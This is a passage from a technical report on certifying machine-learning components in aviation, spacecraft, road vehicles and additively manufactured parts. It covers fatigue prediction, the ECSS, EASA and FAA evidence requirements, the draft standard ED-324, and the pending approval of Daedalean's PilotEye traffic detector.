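Repeated loads can break a part that would survive any one of them. Engineers usually add up the damage with Miner's rule, which ignores the order of the loads. If a part would fail after N cycles at some stress, each such cycle uses 1/N of its life. For example, if a part would fail after 100,000 ordinary landings or 5,000 hard ones, 10,000 ordinary landings use 10% of its life and 500 hard landings use another 10%.

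Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025), in *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, apply learned models to 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft, with Airbus Defence and Space. A single network learned poorly and was hard to interpret, so they divided the job into three phases:

1. Predict the stresses from flight parameters such as speed, altitude and flap setting. On the ground, a simple polynomial in fuel weight is enough.
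2. Predict the damage per flight, with one network for the large cycle between ground and air and another for gusts and manoeuvres.
3. Predict the number of flights until a detectable crack starts.

This division suits the building-block approach because engineers could check the first phase separately, using strain gauges on a test aircraft. The labels for the last phase come from Miner's rule, so the model also learns the rule's simplifications.

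Landing gear is a harder case because cracks grow quickly in its high-strength alloys. Operators therefore retire each part after a fixed number of landings, whether or not anyone has found a crack. To set that number, engineers estimate the part's life from tests and an assumed set of loads, then divide it by a safety factor of at least three. Most landings are gentler than assumed, so measured loads could justify a longer life.

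Holmes and colleagues (2016) dropped a landing gear on a test rig from various heights, with the wheels spinning, and trained models to predict the loads from wheel speed and accelerations. A gauge can measure the load on every drop, whereas using failure as the label would give only one label per destroyed gear. Miner's rule then converts the predicted loads into an estimate of fatigue life.

The same rule can be used to set an acceptance limit. For many metals, life falls with a high power of stress. If that power is 5, a model that underestimates every stress by 10% overestimates life by a factor of 1/0.9⁵, or 1.7, which uses up much of the safety factor of three. If the authority allowed the model a factor of 1.5, its systematic underestimate would have to stay below about 8%. A limit on mean absolute error would not protect against this, because it treats underestimates and overestimates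 alike.

### Damage that nobody has recorded

Sensors fixed to a structure can also detect damage directly. El Mir, King and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems*, distinguish this damage monitoring from operational monitoring, which infers the structure's condition from the loads it has experienced, such as those from a hard landing. Damage monitoring has to establish, in turn, whether there is damage, where it is, how far it has spread, what type it is and how severe it is. The later steps need more labelled examples.

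Those examples are scarce because airlines repair cracks while they are small, and no one deliberately damages aircraft in service to produce training data. The records that exist are scattered among manufacturers, airlines and repair shops, which hesitate to share them with competitors. El Mir and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each company trains the model on its own data and shares only the model. This protects the data but makes learning assurance harder, because no single team can check all the records for wrong labels or trace them to their source.

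Another option is to train only on healthy structures and flag anything unusual, as the ADIMA team did with LED curves. But temperature also changes how a structure vibrates, so a drop in temperature can look like a crack. Developers can measure false alarms from ordinary flights, which are plentiful, but they need damaged parts to measure misses. Even if a monitor detects the damage in all 30 damaged specimens, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Finding cracks in a flat plate is a test near the bottom of the pyramid, and El Mir and colleagues find that researchers still need to validate proposed systems on structures that are not oversimplified.

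### Printed metal parts

Additive manufacturing builds a metal part layer by layer, often by melting powder with a laser. Manufacturers currently release a part if every monitored value, such as laser power or density, stays within its tolerance band. *Data-Based Certification Approach* (Neumann, Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) proposes using neural networks to predict each part's strength from all the values together. A part with slightly low density but an unusually good surface might then pass instead of being scrapped.

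The labels come from pulling or flexing specimens until they break, which cannot be done to a part that will fly. The networks therefore train on specimens that have these test results as well as monitoring records and non-destructive measurements, and then assess parts that have only the records and measurements. Neumann and colleagues examined 309 tensile and 515 fatigue specimens of an aluminium alloy. The data cover 108 properties: 49 process settings, 7 measurements during printing, 26 properties of the powder and 26 measurements of the finished metal. They used about 85% of the specimens for training and 15% for verification. The demonstration part is a bracket for a ventilation duct.

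The team reports no prediction error, so the sample sizes are the best guide to what the method could prove. Fifteen per cent of 309 specimens is about 46. If all 46 predictions were within the limit, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of predictions fall outside it. For the fatigue specimens, about 77, the figure is 4%. The conventional method needs no model and supports a stronger claim from the same specimens, because 99% of the material is stronger than the weakest of 299 random specimens, with 95% confidence.

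The effective sample is probably smaller still, because the specimens came in batches of 103, three for tensile tests and five for fatigue. Any property that is constant within a batch, such as the oxygen content of the powder, may have only three values in the tensile data. A random split also puts specimens from each batch in both the training and test sets. A fair test would hold back whole batches, just as one for a runway detector would hold back whole flights.

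Neumann and colleagues rightly insist that the training data contain anomalies. They also propose using the trained models to identify and drop inspections that add no information. This is riskier, because if no specimen contained a certain kind of crack, the inspection that finds such cracks will look useless. The specimens are also simple bars, while the bracket has corners and thin walls. The conventional approach accounts for this difference with scale factors from tests of part-like features, and the proposal keeps them. The networks then only have to assess whether this print is as good as the prints used to derive those factors.

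### What the space handbook asks

A spacecraft team often has no service data because the spacecraft has not flown yet. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) treats this as the normal case. ECSS brings together the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. The handbook offers guidance and sets no requirements.

The ECSS handbook excludes software of category A, the most critical. Software is in category A if it takes part in a function whose failure could be catastrophic and nothing else could compensate. If independent hardware, category A software or an operating procedure can compensate, the software drops to category B and the handbook applies. ECSS calls this arrangement a safety cage. Loss of a mission without danger to people counts as critical, one step below catastrophic, so the handbook also covers a learned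 function whose failure alone could cause the loss of an uncrewed satellite.

For data quality, ECSS adopts seven properties from Delseny and colleagues, whose working group also included engineers from the car industry: accuracy, accessibility, consistency, relevance, timeliness, traceability and usability. It concedes that they are too generic to assess directly in a project. Its advice on sources is more practical:

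- Real data are representative of space but rare and full of gaps.
- Simulated and synthetic data are plentiful, but the team has to show that they resemble reality.
- Laboratory data come from the real equipment, without the temperature and light of space.
- Altered copies of real data may enlarge the training and validation sets but must stay out of the test set.

ECSS also lists "surrogate data", meaning anonymised or disguised real data. The term is unrelated to surrogate models.

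For data sets below 10,000 samples, ECSS mentions splits such as 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For sets above a million, it mentions 98%, 1% and 1%. By the 3/n rule, the 100 test samples in a set of 1,000 can support an error rate of 3% at best, and the 10,000 in a set of a million can support 0.03%. The number of test samples therefore matters more than their share of the data.

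The only numerical acceptance criterion is a rule of thumb for the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ECSS considers a score above 0.9 very good and would discard a model below 0.8, but says the acceptable level depends on the application. A detector with perfect precision that misses 18% of all hazards scores 0.90. These thresholds may help in choosing between early candidates, but a collision warning needs a limit on misses derived from the hazard. ECSS also suggests comparing the model with a group of experts or existing software, which at least shows whether the model improves on what the mission would otherwise use.

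Testing how a model responds to memory errors is more pressing in space than on an airliner, because radiation can flip bits in memory and change the weights of a frozen model. In a 32-bit weight of 0.5, flipping the last bit changes the value by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. ECSS recommends deliberately flipping bits in the weights to measure the effect, and protecting the model by voting between copies.

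### Road vehicles

The two most important documents for road vehicles are UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800. UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles generally. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for functions that work as designed but are not good enough.

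UL 4600 requires a safety case, the kind of argument that AMLAS also produces, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. The developer chooses and defends the criteria, then keeps measuring performance against them in service. If the developer claims in the safety case that the car overlooks a crossing pedestrian at most once in a million encounters, and the fleet's recorded rate is ten times that, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt.

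ISO/PAS 8800 covers data in more detail. The developer derives requirements for the data set from the safety requirements, analyses the set for shortcomings that could cause harm, verifies it and maintains it after release. The document gives no universal figure for accuracy or coverage either. Its safety analysis of the data set would be a useful addition in aviation, because it starts from the possible harm, whereas EASA's list of quality requirements starts from the properties of good data. A developer who asks how a car could hit a child will look for images of children stepping out between parked cars, but a check of all pairs of ODD parameters might not reveal the need for such images.

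Aviation and the road-vehicle industry also use "edge case" differently. Kaakai and colleagues use it to mean the limit of one parameter. In the road-vehicle industry, it means a rare situation that needs special handling, such as a truck carrying traffic lights, which would be a novelty in the aviation scheme. An aviation team can list and test all its edge cases, because a domain with six parameters has twelve limits, but nobody can check a road developer's claim to have tested every edge case.

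A road-vehicle developer can estimate how often new kinds of unexpected situation will occur. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven. If a fleet has driven 10 million kilometres and met 50 kinds exactly once, a new kind should appear about once every 200,000 kilometres. Aviation could use this method too, for example on records of a runway detector's failures, although its fleets would take much longer to collect them.

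### What carries over

| Aerospace notion | Elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Test data separate from training data | Carries over everywhere, but the unit to hold back changes: a manoeuvre, a print batch, a mission, a city |
| ODD as a set of ranges | Works for loads on a panel; too narrow for streets, where other people decide what happens next |
| Surrogate models tested on calculated labels | Works for stress and fatigue calculations; fails for printed parts, where the reference is a broken specimen |
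| Failure budget per hour | Replaced by load factors and safety factors in structures; hard to demonstrate for a spacecraft that flies once |
| Crew as a backup | Available in most aircraft; absent in a driverless car and often too far away to help a spacecraft |
| Frozen model | Standard for aircraft; hard to reconcile with frequent updates to cars |

Cars accumulate operating hours much faster than aircraft. A million cars that each drive an hour a day log 30 million hours in a month. By the 3/n rule, a month without a given type of failure would show that its rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. An early fleet of learned aircraft systems would need decades to show the same. The result for cars holds only if they reliably record the failure and the month is typical of the year. It also applies only to one version of the model, so a manufacturer that updates the weights must start counting again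 or show why the old hours still apply.

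## What evidence EASA and the FAA accept

An aircraft manufacturer must first agree its evidence with an aviation authority, whereas the developer of a driverless car can choose pass marks and defend them in a safety case. EASA and the FAA both recognise that existing software standards are inadequate for learned components. EASA sets objectives for every step of development, while the FAA asks the applicant to measure six characteristics of the finished model.

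Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European strategy as top-down, because EASA wrote general guidance before it approved any product. They call the American strategy bottom-up, because the FAA settles the criteria with individual applicants and plans to generalise from them later.

### EASA's reasons for examining development

A good test score means little if some of the test flights were also in the training data, and an inspector can discover the overlap only from the development records.

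EASA's senior programme manager for AI, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, says that machine learning requires a move "towards an assurance on the learning". In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says this assurance includes controls on data collection, selection and labelling, as well as robustness tests, configuration control and performance monitoring in service. It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the evidence connects to the aircraft's safety assessment.

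EASA also asks for explainability, which means giving people understandable and reliable information on how the application produces its results. Developers and auditors need it to find the causes of errors, and pilots need it to decide whether to follow a suggestion. For example, a cruise adviser might show the expected fuel saving and the wind forecast behind its advice. If nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

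EASA and the FAA also differ on ethics. EASA's framework includes an assessment of fairness and public confidence. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, leaves ethics out and considers bias only where it affects safety. Its example is a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others.

EASA's requirements depend on the assurance level and on an AI level that describes the human's role. A Level 1 system assists a person, as the cruise adviser does. A Level 2 system decides or acts under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention.

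EASA also matches the evidence it expects to the risk for AI tools used on the ground. If a language model drafts test cases and an engineer independently checks every one, the tool may not need qualification, the formal evidence that a tool can be relied on. But if a network sorts inspection photographs and nobody looks at those it passes, the applicant should qualify it to a level that matches the risk.

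### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA starts from its existing regulations, which require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. Because these regulations do not prescribe how engineers build the system, the FAA expects them to be adequate for learned components too. Its software guidance falls short, however, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements.

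The FAA separates the model, "which is just a mathematical function", from the software and hardware that run it. Conventional methods cover the software and hardware. For the model, the applicant has to show what outputs the function gives for which inputs and how good those outputs are. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has described six characteristics for this purpose in meetings with industry. The applicant turns them into requirements for its system and shows that the deployed version meets them. The examples and the matching EASA objectives in this table are illustrative.

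| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for a cruise adviser | Closest EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Share of recorded flights on which the network matches the conventional algorithm | LM-05 |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Suggestions at permitted weights, and the response to an excessive weight | DA-03, LM-13 |
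| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in prediction | Average extra fuel burned on flights the network has not seen | LM-09, LM-14 |
| Level of confidence | Quantitative assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence interval for that average | LM-04, LM-14 |
| Sensitivity | Change in the output when an input changes | Effect of a 300 kg error in weight | LM-12 |
| Data completeness | Data cover the domain of valid inputs | Flights at all permitted combinations of weight and temperature | DM-07, DM-08 |

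The definitions leave several points for the applicant to settle. "Precision" here means agreement with the data, whereas for a detector it usually means the share of alarms that are correct. "Level of confidence" could mean a confidence interval for the error rate or a score the model outputs with each answer. That score can be high even when the answer is wrong, as with the ADIMA network, which was about 100% confident that electric motors were LEDs.

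The definition of unintended behaviour is also narrow. A runway detector that reports a runway on a highway during a normal approach is inside its operational design domain (ODD), so its output counts as intended behaviour. The applicant has to catch such mistakes through the limits on error. By contrast, the FAA's roadmap proposes the Overarching Properties as a framework, and their innocuity property covers harmful extra behaviour both inside and outside the ODD.

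Sensitivity depends on which output the applicant measures. Suppose the cruise network computes an exact altitude, which the system rounds to the nearest of several levels 2,000 feet apart, and a 300 kg error in weight shifts the exact altitude by 120 feet. If the exact altitude is within 120 feet of the point where rounding switches from one level to the next, the error can change the advice by 2,000 feet. If exact altitudes are spread evenly, this could happen on 240/2,000, or 12%, of flights. A requirement should therefore limit both the shift in exact altitude and the share of flights on which the advice changes.

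Representativeness is missing from the list, although an applicant needs it to estimate the expected error in service.

### The dispute over process

The FAA has told industry that the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the artefact they deploy. But in slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE calls the draft performance-based, arguing that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The draft also requires developers to show that the model keeps its performance on the aircraft's hardware and software.

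The FAA's objection is even weaker against EASA's own objectives, which require the team to repeat its measurements on the inference model. The table above lists a similar EASA objective for every FAA characteristic. EASA mostly adds evidence, such as the source of the labels and the history of each data set, that helps show whether the measurements can be trusted.

EASA reportedly worries that the draft standard will come too late for its own rulemaking, and insists that the standard cover both aircraft and air traffic management, follow the constituent from end to end, and reflect practice from many kinds of project.

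EASA is more convincing when it argues that an authority cannot judge a model apart from its data. The FAA's own list includes data completeness, which no one can measure by running the finished model, so an FAA inspector also has to look at development records. The FAA is more convincing when it doubts that one list of evidence could suit every application. Some of EASA's objectives, such as a useful generalisation bound for a large network, still cannot be met. But the FAA's case-by-case method leaves companies uncertain about which methods are acceptable, and its roadmap acknowledges that this uncertainty is a barrier for them.

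A manufacturer that sells in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the authorities to accept each other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement and to run joint pilot projects. Until then, they advise companies to design learned components to meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter.

### NASA's list of evidence

In May 2024, a NASA team wrote *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) to inform the FAA and the standards committees. The paper defines evidence as a record from the development together with a statement that someone can verify. For example, a log of 10,000 test flights becomes evidence only when the applicant adds a claim that a reviewer can check against it, such as that the network never suggested an unreachable level.

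Their minimum list combines what the two authorities want:

- requirements for the function, its safety constraints and its operating environment
- the choice of algorithm, and the model's design, complexity and performance
- proof that the model performs well enough during development, after training and after conversion into an executable program
- records of implementation and of integration into the larger system
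- verification and validation of each of these

Agogino and colleagues also want data that are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate, which fills the gap in the FAA's six characteristics. Their list covers the kinds of evidence an applicant needs, but not how much is sufficient at each level of criticality or how to determine the criticality of a learned component. They meant to address sufficiency in a later revision. A team could therefore follow all their advice and still not know whether 3,000 test encounters are enough at level C.

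### Recommended Cruise Level

The FAA has worked through what evidence is sufficient for at least one product, the Collins Aerospace cruise adviser. Because the function is only level D, Collins and the FAA could concentrate on new kinds of evidence.

Collins began with a white paper in three parts. The first covered the network's design, intended use and ODD. The second covered the data sets, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, tools and settings. The third gave test results on accuracy, reliability and compliance with the advisory function's requirements. Even for an advisory function, the FAA asked for evidence on data and training as well as test results.

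The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle a question with an applicant when existing guidance does not answer it. The approved paper, SP06883WI-Q, applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment, so Collins can use the agreement for more than one unit.

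The network's assurance requirements were not relaxed even though it is only a small part of a larger piece of software. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to the FAA's caution. Until the agency has more experience, a learned component has to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional one. EASA likewise will not lower a component's assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. The rule makes sense for the cruise adviser, because the network determines the suggestion and the surrounding code only scales numbers and rounds the result.

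The rule is a small burden at level D. At level C, structural coverage and tracing to source code also apply, and the Collins agreement does not settle what should replace them for a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the project demonstrates that "novel ML algorithms can be certified under existing processes". It most directly shows that the FAA will approve a method of compliance for a simple network whose errors have little effect on safety.

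### Why the limits stop at level C

EASA will initially not accept learned constituents at levels A or B, and the first issue of the draft standard has the same limit. The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Its members, who include the authorities, have not agreed on guidance for the higher levels. If the hazard assessment assigns level B to a learned function, the developer cannot use the standard.

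The FAA has no fixed ceiling of this kind. It wants to start with functions whose failure would have minor effects and move up as it gains experience. It also accepts more risk in some kinds of flying than in others, so level D may be appropriate for a small drone's system even if its failure could cause loss of control, which on an airliner would normally call for level A. A company could therefore test methods for assuring a learned flight controller on a drone years before anyone proposed one for passenger aircraft. In 2024 the FAA estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029.

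American manufacturers dislike limits that apply only to AI. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* argues that a learned system should not face stricter requirements than a conventional one with the same risk, and that authorities should judge its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model. By that principle, EASA should not bar a network from a level B function that it would let a conventional program perform. The weakness in this argument is that, even when the risk is equal, a network's developer cannot yet offer evidence as strong as the code traceability and coverage available for a conventional program.

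One way past the ceiling is to add a simple backup that takes over when the learned component goes wrong. The FAA lists this as a research topic and asks why, if the backup can guarantee safe performance, the designer does not use it all the time. The cruise adviser's simple guard can ensure safety by rejecting unreachable levels, but it cannot replace the network because it cannot find the most economical level. The question is harder for a runway detector, because no simple program can find runways in images.

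### Why models may not learn in service

The FAA calls a model that stays fixed after training "learned AI" and one that keeps changing in operation "learning AI". If 1,000 airplanes used learning AI, the fleet would soon carry 1,000 different networks. The applicant could not test each one, so it would have to prove that the learning process can never produce an unsafe network. The FAA considers this a lower-priority research problem and in 2024 expected it to remain one for more than three years.

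Manufacturers may still improve a learned model by recording data in service, training a new version on the ground and releasing it. Each version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often they can update. For example, a team that needs 3,000 fresh approaches to test each version and records 400 a week can release at most about seven versions a year.

The ban on learning in service allows reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because a developer can train the model in a simulator and then freeze it. The first issue of the draft standard excludes reinforcement learning anyway, but the committee plans to include it in the second.

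### The rules as of December 2026

EASA's first binding text on learned components is *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). It is a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority imposes when its rules do not cover a new feature. EASA issued it after proposals to embed neural networks in aircraft systems, and it adds to the certification rules for small airplanes. The applicant must meet each applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper. EASA justifies the condition by gaps in the rules on explainability and ethics, but the objectives also cover data and training.

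The UK Civil Aviation Authority has included this text in its own consultation and warns readers to look up the applicable UK law separately. If the UK adopts the text unchanged, applicants there will work to objectives that EASA published in 2021 for Level 1 systems only.

General rules for the EU are still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. Under Article 10 of the Act, training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb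 reported on 10 September that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but still unpublished in September, will add the general framework to the rules for each aviation domain.

EASA's technical guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026, EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, the last issue planned under its current roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or logic) and Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent. The proposal widens the range of systems an applicant can discuss with EASA but does not commit EASA to certifying them.

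The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. For civil aviation, as for cars and railways, it relies on the sector's own legislation (legal update on Mondaq, 2026), and Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation for this purpose. Amendments that became applicable in July 2026 postponed the obligations for AI safety components in products under EU sector laws to 2 August 2028, which should ease EASA's worry about the timing of the standard. They also narrowed the definition of "safety component", so functions that only assist users or optimise performance are no longer automatically high-risk, provided that their failure creates no health or safety risk. A cruise adviser might benefit from this change, but it would still need approval under aviation rules.

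The standard, ED-324, is late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still lists ED-324 as under development, and at the end of October EUROCAE still showed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The worked use cases, which would show applicants how to apply the standard, have a target date of June 2027.

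In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA planned a policy statement that would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early, whether in the aircraft or in writing certification documents. A memo would list points to discuss in each project. From early 2026, position papers would draw general positions from several issue papers on the same kind of use, and advisory circulars would follow at no stated date. In August 2025, The Air Current reported that the FAA was also preparing an Automation Framework, with principles and definitions for highly automated aircraft (Head, 2025). In 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both EASA and the FAA as still developing guidance. For an American applicant, the project-specific issue paper is the route with a documented result.

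### The first approvals

The product closest to approval at level C has been a traffic detector from Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on its early reports. Cameras scan the sky and a neural network finds other aircraft, including gliders that transmit no signal. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (June 2025) reported that Daedalean was seeking EASA and FAA approval at the same time for two versions, PilotEye for airplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. It had completed two of the four audits in which an authority reviews a software project.

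PilotEye's expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025, and AIN gave the end of 2025. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA still described it as undergoing certification. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said a traffic detection system, probably PilotEye, might be certified in early 2026.

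In January 2026 the defence manufacturer Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. In its press release, Destinus promises continued work on civil aviation but gives more space to missiles, interceptors and drone swarms. It calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in the company description at the end, but announces no approval. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have announced approval of either version by December 2026.
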